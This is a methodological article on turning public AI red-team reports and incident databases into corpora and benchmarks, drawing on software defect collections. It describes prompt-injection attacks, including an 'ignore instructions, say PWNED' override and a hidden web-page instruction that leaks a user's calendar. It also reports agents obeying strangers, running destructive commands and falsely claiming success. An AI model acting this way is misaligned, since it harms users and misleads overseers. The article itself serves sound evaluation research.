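# Building Taxonomies and Benchmarks from Public AI Red-Team Reports

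## What red-team reports and software defect corpora are

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it misbehave to learn how it fails. Testers might coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or trick an AI agent into emailing private files to a stranger. Many publish what they find. A *red-team report* is an account of a failure by someone who went looking for it. Journalists, users and public databases also describe failures that nobody provoked. The wider term *failure report* covers any public account of an AI system misbehaving.

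One report helps the developer whose system failed. A classified collection of reports can also show which kinds of failure recur and supply tests for the next model. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, explains why such tests are needed. Red teaming is often episodic, so a team may find a serious weakness once and nobody tests the next version for it. The closest precedent for AI testers comes from software engineers, who have had a similar problem with bugs. Since the 1990s, they have gathered faulty programs into shared collections that anyone can use to test debugging tools.

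### Red teaming and what its reports contain

*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the term "red-teaming" to Cold War military simulations in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team the home side. Security professionals then adopted it for simulated attacks on buildings and computer networks. AI testers mostly attack models with words. At the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Their tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET objects that this resembles stress testing more than a break-in, and that it leaves out attacks such as stealing the model itself.

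Official definitions of red-teaming are broad. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes testing for a system's limitations and potential for misuse. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected to wording almost identical to NIST's in a White House executive order because it did not specify who should take part, what they should look for or how they should document their findings.

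Much red teaming is now automated. One model writes attacks, a second (the *target*) answers them, and a third (the *judge*) decides whether each answer counts as a failure. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats these as the three basic components. The judge can also be a person or an ordinary program.

Exercises described as red-teaming can differ widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some were little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others ran past five hundred words or set out criteria for each category of harm. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three areas of harm at three levels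 of detail, and gave all 45 versions to the same attacker model, which made 22,500 attacks on five targets. The *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts or test items on which the system fails within a stated number of tries, was higher for instructions that contained examples and lower for instructions that defined the harm. Two reports on the same model can therefore disagree solely because their instructions differed, and readers need to see the instructions to know whether this happened.

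*Agents of Chaos* (2026) is a detailed public report on a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with language-model agents that had email accounts, persistent memory, file systems and the ability to run commands on a computer. In the report's eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The researchers also described some of the attacks that failed, which matters for estimating how often attacks succeed.

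Many public reports contain less detail. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found that specific harmful outputs had been published from only three. Only one team, at Anthropic, released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Some omissions are deliberate, because describing a national-security risk can itself be dangerous. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard report that would include the system and time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and how often the bad output appears.

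### Basic terms

Writers on AI failures use several overlapping words for them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a paper that introduces a shared form for reporting failures, define four:

- A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a policy, explicit or implicit, about the system's safety, its security or other undesirable effects of its use.
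- An *incident* is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.
- A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use this word.
- A *vulnerability* has the same definition as a hazard, but it is the security profession's word, used for threats to software.

An agent that takes orders from strangers has a flaw, even if no stranger has noticed. A safety engineer might call the flaw a hazard, and a security engineer might call it a vulnerability. If a stranger uses it to wipe a company's files, that event is an incident. *Flaw* is the broadest of these terms because it requires neither malice nor harm, and it fits most of what red teamers report.

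A *record* is one failure report rewritten into fixed fields, with its evidence and status. A *corpus* is a documented collection of records made for reuse. A *taxonomy* is a set of categories with rules for assigning records to them. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems.

Anthropic's 38,961 attacks show how a corpus, a taxonomy and a benchmark differ. The attacks are the raw material for a corpus. Sorting them by the kind of harm sought would require a taxonomy, and would label each attack without changing which ones are in the collection. To make a benchmark, somebody would have to select attacks, set how many tries each model gets and choose a judge, so two people could build quite different benchmarks from the same material. The common phrase "red-teaming dataset" doesn't distinguish a corpus from a benchmark. *Red Teaming LLMs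 as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for collections of prompts or conversations designed to draw out harmful behaviour, and such a collection may or may not come with a scoring rule.

### Defect corpora

A *defect corpus* is a collection of real software bugs, often with the faulty code, the fixed code and tests that fail only on the faulty version. One of the most widely used is Defects4J, which contains bugs from Java programs. When Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) introduced it, researchers mostly evaluated their testing tools on faults they had planted themselves, because extracting real ones took so much work. The main existing repository held 35 real bugs in Java programs, and half of those programs were no longer than about 120 lines.

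The first release of Defects4J had 357 bugs from five programs. A script searched each program's history for changes that developers had linked to an entry in their bug tracker. Another automatic step discarded every test that failed on the fixed version, ran the remaining tests on the faulty one, and kept the bug only if the fault made at least one of them fail. A person then compared the two versions and removed any changes that were not part of the fix, because developers often repair a bug and add a feature in the same change. If the feature stayed in, a test written for the fixed version could fail on the faulty one only because the feature was missing, and a researcher would wrongly credit the test with catching the bug.

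Each bug in Defects4J has a faulty version, a fixed version that differs only by the repair, and at least one test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. Zhu and Rubio-González report in *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets* (2023) that the collection contains 864 bugs and took more than eight years of manual work. The project page now lists 854 active bugs from 17 programs, plus 10 that its maintainers retired because newer versions of Java had changed the programs' behaviour.

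*From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 151 software defect corpora. The researchers searched four bibliographic databases for peer-reviewed papers published before 2025 and found 23,057 after removing duplicates. Two of them screened the titles and abstracts, read 329 papers in full and kept 150, one of which introduced two corpora. They agreed on 308 of the 329 papers, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.871 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The survey recorded what each corpus contains, where its bugs came from, how it presents them and whether it is still available. The most common source, used by 66 corpora, was issue reports, the written complaints that users and developers file about a program, which are also the closest thing in software to a failure report.

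Zhu, Furth and colleagues distinguished three levels of presentation, which they call meta, code and execution, for the 133 corpora that were still available. Their survey covers only software. The AI counterparts in the last column are this reference's own comparison.

| Level | What the corpus supplies for each bug | Corpora | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only (meta) | Text: a summary, labels, links to the original report | 65 | Prose account of the failure |
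| Code | The faulty code or the change that fixed it, without the means to run it | 23 | Transcript of the exact inputs and outputs |
| Runnable (execution) | A complete program, or a framework that rebuilds it and reproduces the bug | 45 | Runnable test with the inputs, the settings and a judge |

Like a code excerpt, a transcript lets a reader study exactly what happened but not reproduce it without the rest of the system. Agent transcripts leave out much of what is needed to reproduce a failure. In *Agents of Chaos*, a transcript of the conversation alone would have shown an agent reporting success. The report was false, but this was visible only in the state of the computer, so a runnable test of that failure would have to include the computer.

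Researchers seem to prefer corpora they can run, but the evidence is mixed. Runnable corpora receive an average of 53.65 citations a year, compared with 21.01 for code-level corpora and 18.07 for those with descriptions only. The medians are 12.00, 12.75 and 8.50, respectively, so a typical runnable corpus is cited no more than a typical code-level one. A few very popular runnable corpora evidently raise the average.

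### Where bugs and model failures differ

Three differences limit the analogy, and the most obvious is that a model's output varies between runs. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a dangerous answer on the next. Defects4J excludes tests that fail only intermittently. An AI corpus with that rule would exclude an attack that works one time in ten, which is a serious failure because someone who makes ten independent tries has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This is why Longpre and Appel want reports to include a frequency, and why an attack success rate means little without the number of tries. Software bugs that depend on the timing of parallel processes are also intermittent, and 11 of the 151 corpora include them.

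Often there is also no agreed specification for the model to violate. *Bugs.jar*, another Java corpus, treats each program's test suite as its specification of correct behaviour, so a failed test is enough to establish a bug. Real software development is less clear-cut. Just and colleagues found that developers had labelled documentation corrections as bug fixes, and had to decide for themselves what to count. Still, somebody had made a repair, and a test recorded what the repaired program should do. With AI systems, people can disagree earlier, about what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used red-teaming datasets and find a different idea of harm in each. In HH-RLHF it rests on people's preferences between answers, in AdvBench on violations of the model's own safety constraints, in BeaverTails on successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions)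 and unsafe output, and in HarmBench on a standard list of categories. Drawing on interviews with 22 practitioners, the researchers argue that testers construct harmfulness through such choices rather than discovering it as a fixed property. Even if one doubts this philosophical claim, an output can be a failure under one of these definitions and acceptable under another. The FLARE-AI definition of a flaw allows for this by referring to an "explicit or implicit policy", but somebody still has to specify which policy applies.

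The version of a model that a red-team report describes may also no longer be available. A company that serves a model over the internet can alter or withdraw it, and then nobody outside the company can check an old report by repeating the test. Models with downloadable weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are an exception, as long as somebody keeps a copy. Defects4J, by contrast, can fetch a ten-year-old version of a program from the project's own history. Old software can stop running when the components it depends on change, but researchers still have the code and can try to repair it.

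### Who uses these collections

Zhu, Furth and colleagues also classified the papers that cite the five most-cited defect corpora, to see how researchers use them. They used a language model to do this, and its labels exactly matched their own on 93 of the 100 papers they checked. Most direct uses of the corpora are either studies of the bugs themselves or comparisons of tools. For example, one group analysed 395 repairs from Defects4J to see what kinds of change a repair program would need to be able to make, and another ran eleven automatic repair programs on the bugs in five corpora.

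Collections of AI failures are used by similar people, and also by the developers who have to fix the models. Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones, so a company can learn of a fault in its own model from a report about a competitor's. Evaluators want tests they can repeat on several models or on successive versions of one, and Anthropic released its attacks partly to help others test their models.

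Red-team reports are hardest to use for counting kinds of failure, because the testers decide where to look. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there, and that harder areas may have gone untested. In a tally of such reports, the easy area would look like the model's main weakness.

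## Choosing which reports to collect

Every public source of failure reports has its own bias, so the choice of sources determines much of what a corpus can show. Defect corpora are a clear example, because a bug appears in each kind of source only after something specific has happened to it.

### How software sources limit which bugs appear

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 151 defect corpora. Of these, 66 (43.7%) used issue reports and 50 (33.1%) used version control systems, which store every past change to a program. Fewer used catalogues of security vulnerabilities (15), programmers' question-and-answer forums (10) or the logs of automatic testing (8). A corpus can use several sources, so these groups overlap.

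An issue report exists only if somebody noticed the bug and wrote it up. A change history is mostly useful for bugs that somebody has fixed, and the researcher still has to recognise the fix among thousands of other changes. Automatic test logs contain only bugs that made a test fail, so they leave out mistakes that a programmer caught before submitting the code and those that appeared only once customers were using the program. Vulnerability catalogues cover only security faults.

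The search method narrows the selection again. Keyword matching is the most common method, used for 64 corpora (42.4%). One group accepted any change whose description contained "fix", "repair", "patch", "bug", "issue", "problem" or "fault". That rule excludes a crash fix described as "handle empty input" but includes "fix spelling in manual". Zhu and colleagues note that keyword matching has limited precision and suggest that people use it because it is simple. For 16 corpora, researchers chose bugs by hand, which let them judge importance but produced smaller collections, with a median of 298 entries against 1,158 for automatic collection.

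The lesson applies directly to AI. A search for "jailbreak" finds posts by people who know the word but misses a post by a parent who describes, in ordinary language, what a chatbot told their child.

### Crowds and competitions

Anthropic's 38,961 attacks come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The workers largely chose their own topics. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects what those people thought of trying. About 46% of the attacks target a single model, because the researchers wanted to use those conversations to train another model to score harmfulness.

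The researchers did not know what expertise their workers had. They mention that specialists who tested the image generator DALL·E 2 had covered copyright and trademarks, which were missing from the researchers' own list of harms. The difference between images and text may partly explain this gap, but crowdworkers are also unlikely to look for trademark problems.

The public exercise at DEF CON in 2023 was shorter and broader. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, count 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. Participants had two and a half days and 21 set challenges on bias, other harms and security, according to the press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. That works out at about eight conversations each, which favours failures that a newcomer can find quickly. The organisers did widen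 the pool by bringing in 220 students from 18 states. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, studied three public events and interviewed 26 people, and they object that the public gets to test only systems that companies have already built. (The 2024 exercise asked for flaws that the model's documentation had missed, as a winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.)

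A competition the same year produced far more text. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes how 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts for ten set challenges. In the first challenge, the model had instructions to translate the participant's text into Spanish, and an attacker might tell it to ignore those instructions and announce "I have been PWNED". Entries like this are good evidence of how people override an instruction, but we can infer little from them about whether the same model would help somebody commit a crime.

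Newer models have replaced the ones tested in all three collections. An attack from 2022 or 2023 shows that a method worked then, but only rerunning it on a current model can show whether it still does.

The largest continuing source is the Arena, a series of public competitions run by the testing company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes. One of the earlier contests, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), offered money for attacks in areas including malicious code, misinformation and violent content.

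A later contest shows how prizes can favor some attacks over others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 people who competed for $40,000 by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and files that an agent would read. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. An attack that worked but that the agent mentioned to its user earned nothing in those scenarios, though a company deploying the agent would want to know about it.

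Participants' skill mattered as much as money. One participant wrote all 63 versions of the most widely effective template, which described the agent as being inside a simulation with a control panel. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered the contest, readers of the data might have concluded that no such general weakness existed.

Most of these attacks are also unavailable to outsiders. Gray Swan released 95 of them, all of which worked against the open-weight model Qwen but not against any closed-source model. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and government institutes in Britain and the United States received everything. Withholding working attacks is reasonable, but it leaves the public with an unrepresentative sample. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of attacks on other models, those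 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen never succeeded against Opus. A corpus built from the public 95 would therefore contain the attacks least likely to work against a well-defended system.

### Forums and incident databases

People also share jailbreaks and strange outputs on forums and social media on their own initiative. The size of a collection of these posts depends on the sites, dates and search terms the collector chooses. The main gap is failed attacks, because people seldom post the prompts that didn't work. A post may also omit the model's version or the full reply. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in bug corpora drawn from programmers' forums, where the problems are practical and common but the text is unstructured and uneven in quality.

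Incident databases start from harm in the world. Volunteers submit mostly news articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide what to accept. The AIID's working definition covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined it for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so the AIID, like Anthropic's dataset, has a small group of prolific submitters.

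The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the same date. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial platform. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that newspapers cover again weeks later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

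AIID entries need care for a different reason, since one entry can cover many harms. The AIID's editors had to consider whether to count the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud, as one incident or as one for each affected family.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records weaknesses in AI systems and is modelled on the catalogues that security professionals keep for software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that all three databases are limited to what people have published or volunteered, mostly in outline. The paper is concerned with finding the causes of incidents, and an outline rarely gives enough detail for that.

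Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise that AI was involved, and a record has to survive. That record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. Because the chances of passing each filter multiply, modest differences at each one become large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dramatic kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a quiet kind has a 50% chance. About 53% of the dramatic cases reach the database (0.9⁶), compared with 1.6% of the quiet ones (0.5⁶). If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain 34 dramatic cases for every quiet one.

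News interest affects several of these filters at once. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the AIID over-represents events that grab attention or bear on a current debate. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that technical failures in which nobody dies are less likely to become news, and that reports can take months to enter a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found no child's own account among them. Every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. The study's sources were mainly in English, and gradual harms such as emotional dependence rarely produced a reportable event.

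Attention can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each new incident less newsworthy. Its authors suspect that under-reporting is the much stronger effect, but the database alone cannot show whether they are right.

### What developers choose to disclose

Developers know about many failures that journalists never hear of, and they describe some of them in system cards, which accompany a new model and summarise the tests on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, is a related document that covers Gray Swan's competition on hidden instructions, which had run six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Results like these help buyers compare models but are less useful for a corpus, because nobody can turn an overall score into a record without the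 attack and the model's reply.

In 2026, laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also published reports on individual incidents. An organisation writing about its own incident can consult logs that reporters don't see, so its report can support an unusually detailed record. But it also decides which incidents to write about and what to leave out. A company that invests more in detection will also find more failures, and may look worse than a competitor that invests little.

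Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, measured how much companies leave out of the filings that US securities law requires. They matched 9,001 incidents from three public databases against 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents they had filings from both before and after the event, and in half of these cases the company had never disclosed that type of risk. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These filings are written for investors, so the percentages may not hold for system cards. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an AI company will volunteer failures that don't hurt its business.

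New reporting laws may not help. The EU's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents, but these reports go to the authorities, who have no duty to publish them.

### What 499 incidents can and cannot show

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful attempts to learn from incident databases. The team combined the AIID with the AIAAIC repository, which people also review by hand, and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and it defines an incident more broadly. Two researchers coded each case for up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every contributing failure.

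Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents, many of them deepfakes. Problems with how developers had collected and used data came next with 86, then undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI with 80, and hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, with 56. Most of the people harmed had not been using the system. Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents, which found that harm fell mainly on users. They take the contrast as a sign that generative AI fails differently from older AI. It might also come from differences in method, since the earlier researchers used language models to classify incidents.

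Only 19 of the 499 incidents involved a system's weakness against adversarial prompts, the failure that most red teamers set out to find. This low count is weak evidence against the value of red teaming, because a successful jailbreak may leave no visible victim and the person who carried it out has little reason to report it. But it does affect the taxonomy. One built from incidents alone would give this failure a single small category, while one built from Arena attacks would need dozens of categories for it and might have none for deepfakes.

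The study by Li and colleagues is good evidence that these kinds of failure occur, but weak evidence of how often. The researchers warn that their dataset is probably not representative in either scope or frequency. They expect sensational and familiar topics such as deepfakes to be over-reported. Faults in design and development are probably under-reported, because companies have little incentive to publish them, and so is AI use that students and employees conceal. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers coded it by assuming the worst case.

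### Why counts are not rates

Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in one year, and it receives 100 failure reports. The next year, it receives 200 reports from four million uses. Reports have doubled, but the rate has halved, from 100 per million uses to 50. These numbers are invented, but use of real systems has grown fast enough for the same thing to happen.

Even the halved rate is a rate of *reports*. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

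reports = uses × failures per use × share of failures that somebody reports

If the share of failures that gets reported stayed the same, the chatbot failed half as often per use. But it was as unreliable as before if that share also halved, perhaps because newspapers lost interest. We can't tell which happened from the count of reports, even after dividing it by use.

The self-harm case from Mengesha and colleagues shows the difference with real data. Raw matches in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Using other sources, the researchers estimated that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. The estimated share of bad responses therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%, while their number rose about 1.7-fold,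 far less than the nearly tenfold rise in matches.

That estimate is fragile because the share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's own measurements of ChatGPT, which the researchers extended to all chatbots. The improvement therefore largely reflects what OpenAI reported about its own product. With rough allowances for error, the researchers' model gave a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the evidence could not support any classification.

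Red-team exercises can report a success rate, but the rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack and read the reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real attackers succeed, because participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

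### A procedure for choosing reports

These effects are present in every source, so the practical aim is to choose sources for a particular purpose and document the choices so that others can check them. The following steps suit a team collecting, for example, reports of failures by office agents.

1. **State the intended use.** A team that wants ideas for tests needs variety and enough detail to repeat each failure. It can accept a biased sample. A team that wants to know which failures are most common needs figures on use and on reporting, and most public collections cannot supply them. It is better to find this out before reading a thousand reports.

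2. **Write the inclusion rules before searching.** They should specify the systems, dates and languages covered, the least evidence a report must contain, and what counts as a failure. Li and colleagues' data show how much depends on that last rule. If a failure means that the system broke its developer's policy, a deepfake from an app designed to make deepfakes is out, and many of the 198 cases of malicious use may go with it. The rules also need to cover repeats. The AIID's editors have proposed the term *variant* for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one.

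3. **List the sources and what each one misses.** The list should give the date of every search and the exact search words. Two news-based databases have much the same gaps, so adding the second mostly adds duplicates. A team with one incident database would usually gain more from a competition dataset or a set of laboratory reports.

4. **Sample by stratum.** A *stratum* is a group of reports that share some feature, such as their source or the type of system. Imagine a pool of 900 competition attacks, 80 database incidents and 20 laboratory reports. A random sample of 100 would contain about 90 attacks, 8 incidents and 2 laboratory reports. Taking 40, 40 and 20 instead gives the team enough of each to study, as long as nobody later reads those proportions as frequencies. Dziemian and colleagues did something similar when they took at most nine successful attacks for each pairing of model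 and scenario, which left 2,679. Only 44 of these had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, since a cap can restrain a large stratum but cannot fill a small one. A cap on reports from any one tester would also be sensible, given how few people produce most attacks.

5. **Log every exclusion with its reason.** If a team rejects 300 of 1,000 reports for lacking a transcript, and 200 of those were not in English, then its evidence rule has also acted as a language rule. Only the log would reveal this. It also lets a later team reverse the decision without repeating the search.

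## Turning each report into a checked record

The reports a team chooses come in whatever form their authors used, from contest logs to forum posts with a screenshot. Zhu and colleagues note a similar problem in software, where issue reports often leave out the environment or configuration in which a bug appeared, so a corpus built from them usually needs a lot of manual work before anyone can reproduce its bugs.

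In one invented case, a tester asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction. The assistant follows the instruction, opens the user's calendar and sends the appointments to the page's owner. The tester posts a screenshot with the comment that the assistant leaks calendars. The claim may be true and important, but a reader can't tell which product the tester used, whether the leak happened once or every time, or whether it depended on an unusual setting.

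### The fields and the reasons for them

Before designing the FLARE-AI form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI failures. The shortest form, for reporting security problems to OpenAI, has 7 fields. The longest has 53 and belongs to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longer forms don't always collect more. The OECD's proposed form covers 21 kinds of information in 29 fields, while MITRE's covers 19 in 53.

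The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who receive reports wanted plenty of detail, but people who write them warned that long forms would put reporters off. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. A corpus team has more freedom because it fills in the fields itself, but it still needs an "unknown" option. An early design of FLARE-AI lacked that option for the model's name, which would have forced some reporters to pick a wrong name.

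The table gives a workable minimum, filled in for the calendar case.

| Field | Calendar example | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Product name, model name, build of 3 March | A company can change the model behind a product without changing the name |
| Access route | Company's own website, with browsing and calendar access switched on | Tools, filters and built-in instructions differ between routes |
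| Settings | Default randomness, memory off, English, test account | Any of these can change how often the failure occurs |
| Full exchange | User's request, the page as the assistant received it, every action it took, final reply | The reply alone would not show where the instruction came from |
| Expected behaviour | Summarise the page and send nothing to outsiders, under the company's privacy policy of 1 February | Without a stated expectation, nobody can say that the system failed |
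| Number of attempts | 7 failures in 50 runs | One failure in one run and one in a thousand are different findings |
| Evidence | Logs of all 50 runs and a saved copy of the page, each file with a description | Other people can check the claim |
| Status | Reproduced by a second tester on 10 March | Readers can see how far to trust the record |

Many reporting forms collect too little information for the first two rows. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, which matters for local law. Most of the 12 systems request only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The name "Claude", for example, covers several families and versions of Anthropic's models, which have different modes and are available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products.

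The cause of a failure belongs in a separate, optional field. FLARE-AI asks which factors were responsible, such as the training data or the developer's hidden instructions. Academic researchers objected that an outsider often can't know this about a closed system. A guess may still help if the record labels it as a guess.

Some evidence should never enter the corpus. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime, even if an AI system generated them and the holder only wants to document the fault. FLARE-AI includes a question about such material at the start. If a report involves it, the system blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

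### One bad output or a systematic flaw

A single bad output is often weak evidence, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) give the example of a spam filter. A report that one junk email got through is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may require only new training data, but a report of an easy way to get around the filter is valuable. They add that some failures are so unacceptable that one is enough.

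Their paper proposed a formal procedure for reporting flaws, which the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise then tried out. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. The Allen Institute for AI offered its language model OLMo as the target, with documentation that deliberately claimed more than the model could achieve. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

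The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure. One man, whom the researchers call the security engineer, kept submitting single prompts that had produced harmful answers and was frustrated when the panel refused them. Each prompt might have pointed to a general weakness or been a lucky success among many tries.

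During the first day, the panel responded by creating two prizes: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The small prize kept people going, but it also made mass-producing jailbreaks profitable, so the panel stopped paying for single ones at the end of that day. A participant with a jailbreak then had to demonstrate a more general failure and try for the $500. This annoyed the engineer again, but after several discussions with the panel he won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He took home $2,350 in total, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would have persisted without the early $50 payments.

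A corpus team can follow the same principle without paying anyone. It can record a single bad output but label it as a single output, so that nobody later counts fifty variations on one jailbreak as fifty flaws.

The organisers also logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that had failed to produce a bad answer. When the panel spot-checked the logs, it found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data. The software didn't let participants mark each reply as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe those judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider adding safe/unsafe labels the most powerful improvement the organisers could make. A record of 50 runs should therefore include a label for each run as well as the total.

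### What the panel found out about the filter

A second model, WildGuard, screened the participants' conversations with OLMo for harmful requests and answers. While processing the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the two models more permissively than it expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system sent the prompt back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, rather than inserting a guaranteed refusal. OLMo could still answer, which made jailbreaks easier, and the participants had no way of knowing about this setup.

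Many of the reports were therefore partly about that connection. A record that listed only "OLMo" would lead readers to blame the model for a fault in how the system was assembled, and a researcher who ran OLMo with a stricter filter might fail to reproduce the result and wrongly conclude that the report was false. The model field should list any filter and what happens when it detects something, or be marked as unknown if this information isn't available, as is usually the case with commercial products.

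The expected behaviour in each record needs a date because documentation can change. Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the point and changed the documentation to rule out legal use. An answer that contradicted the documentation before the change would have been outside its scope afterwards.

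### Repeated runs

Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to include how often the flaw occurs, but an estimate from a small number of runs is uncertain. In the calendar case, the assistant revealed the calendar in 7 of 50 runs of the same request, a rate of 14%. Another 50 runs might easily have produced 4 failures or 11.

The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express this uncertainty. Let *p* be the observed rate, *n* the number of runs, and *z* a constant that is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Then:

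centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.14 and n = 50, the centre is 16.6% and the half-width is 9.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 7.0% to 26.2%. If many testers each did 50 runs and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

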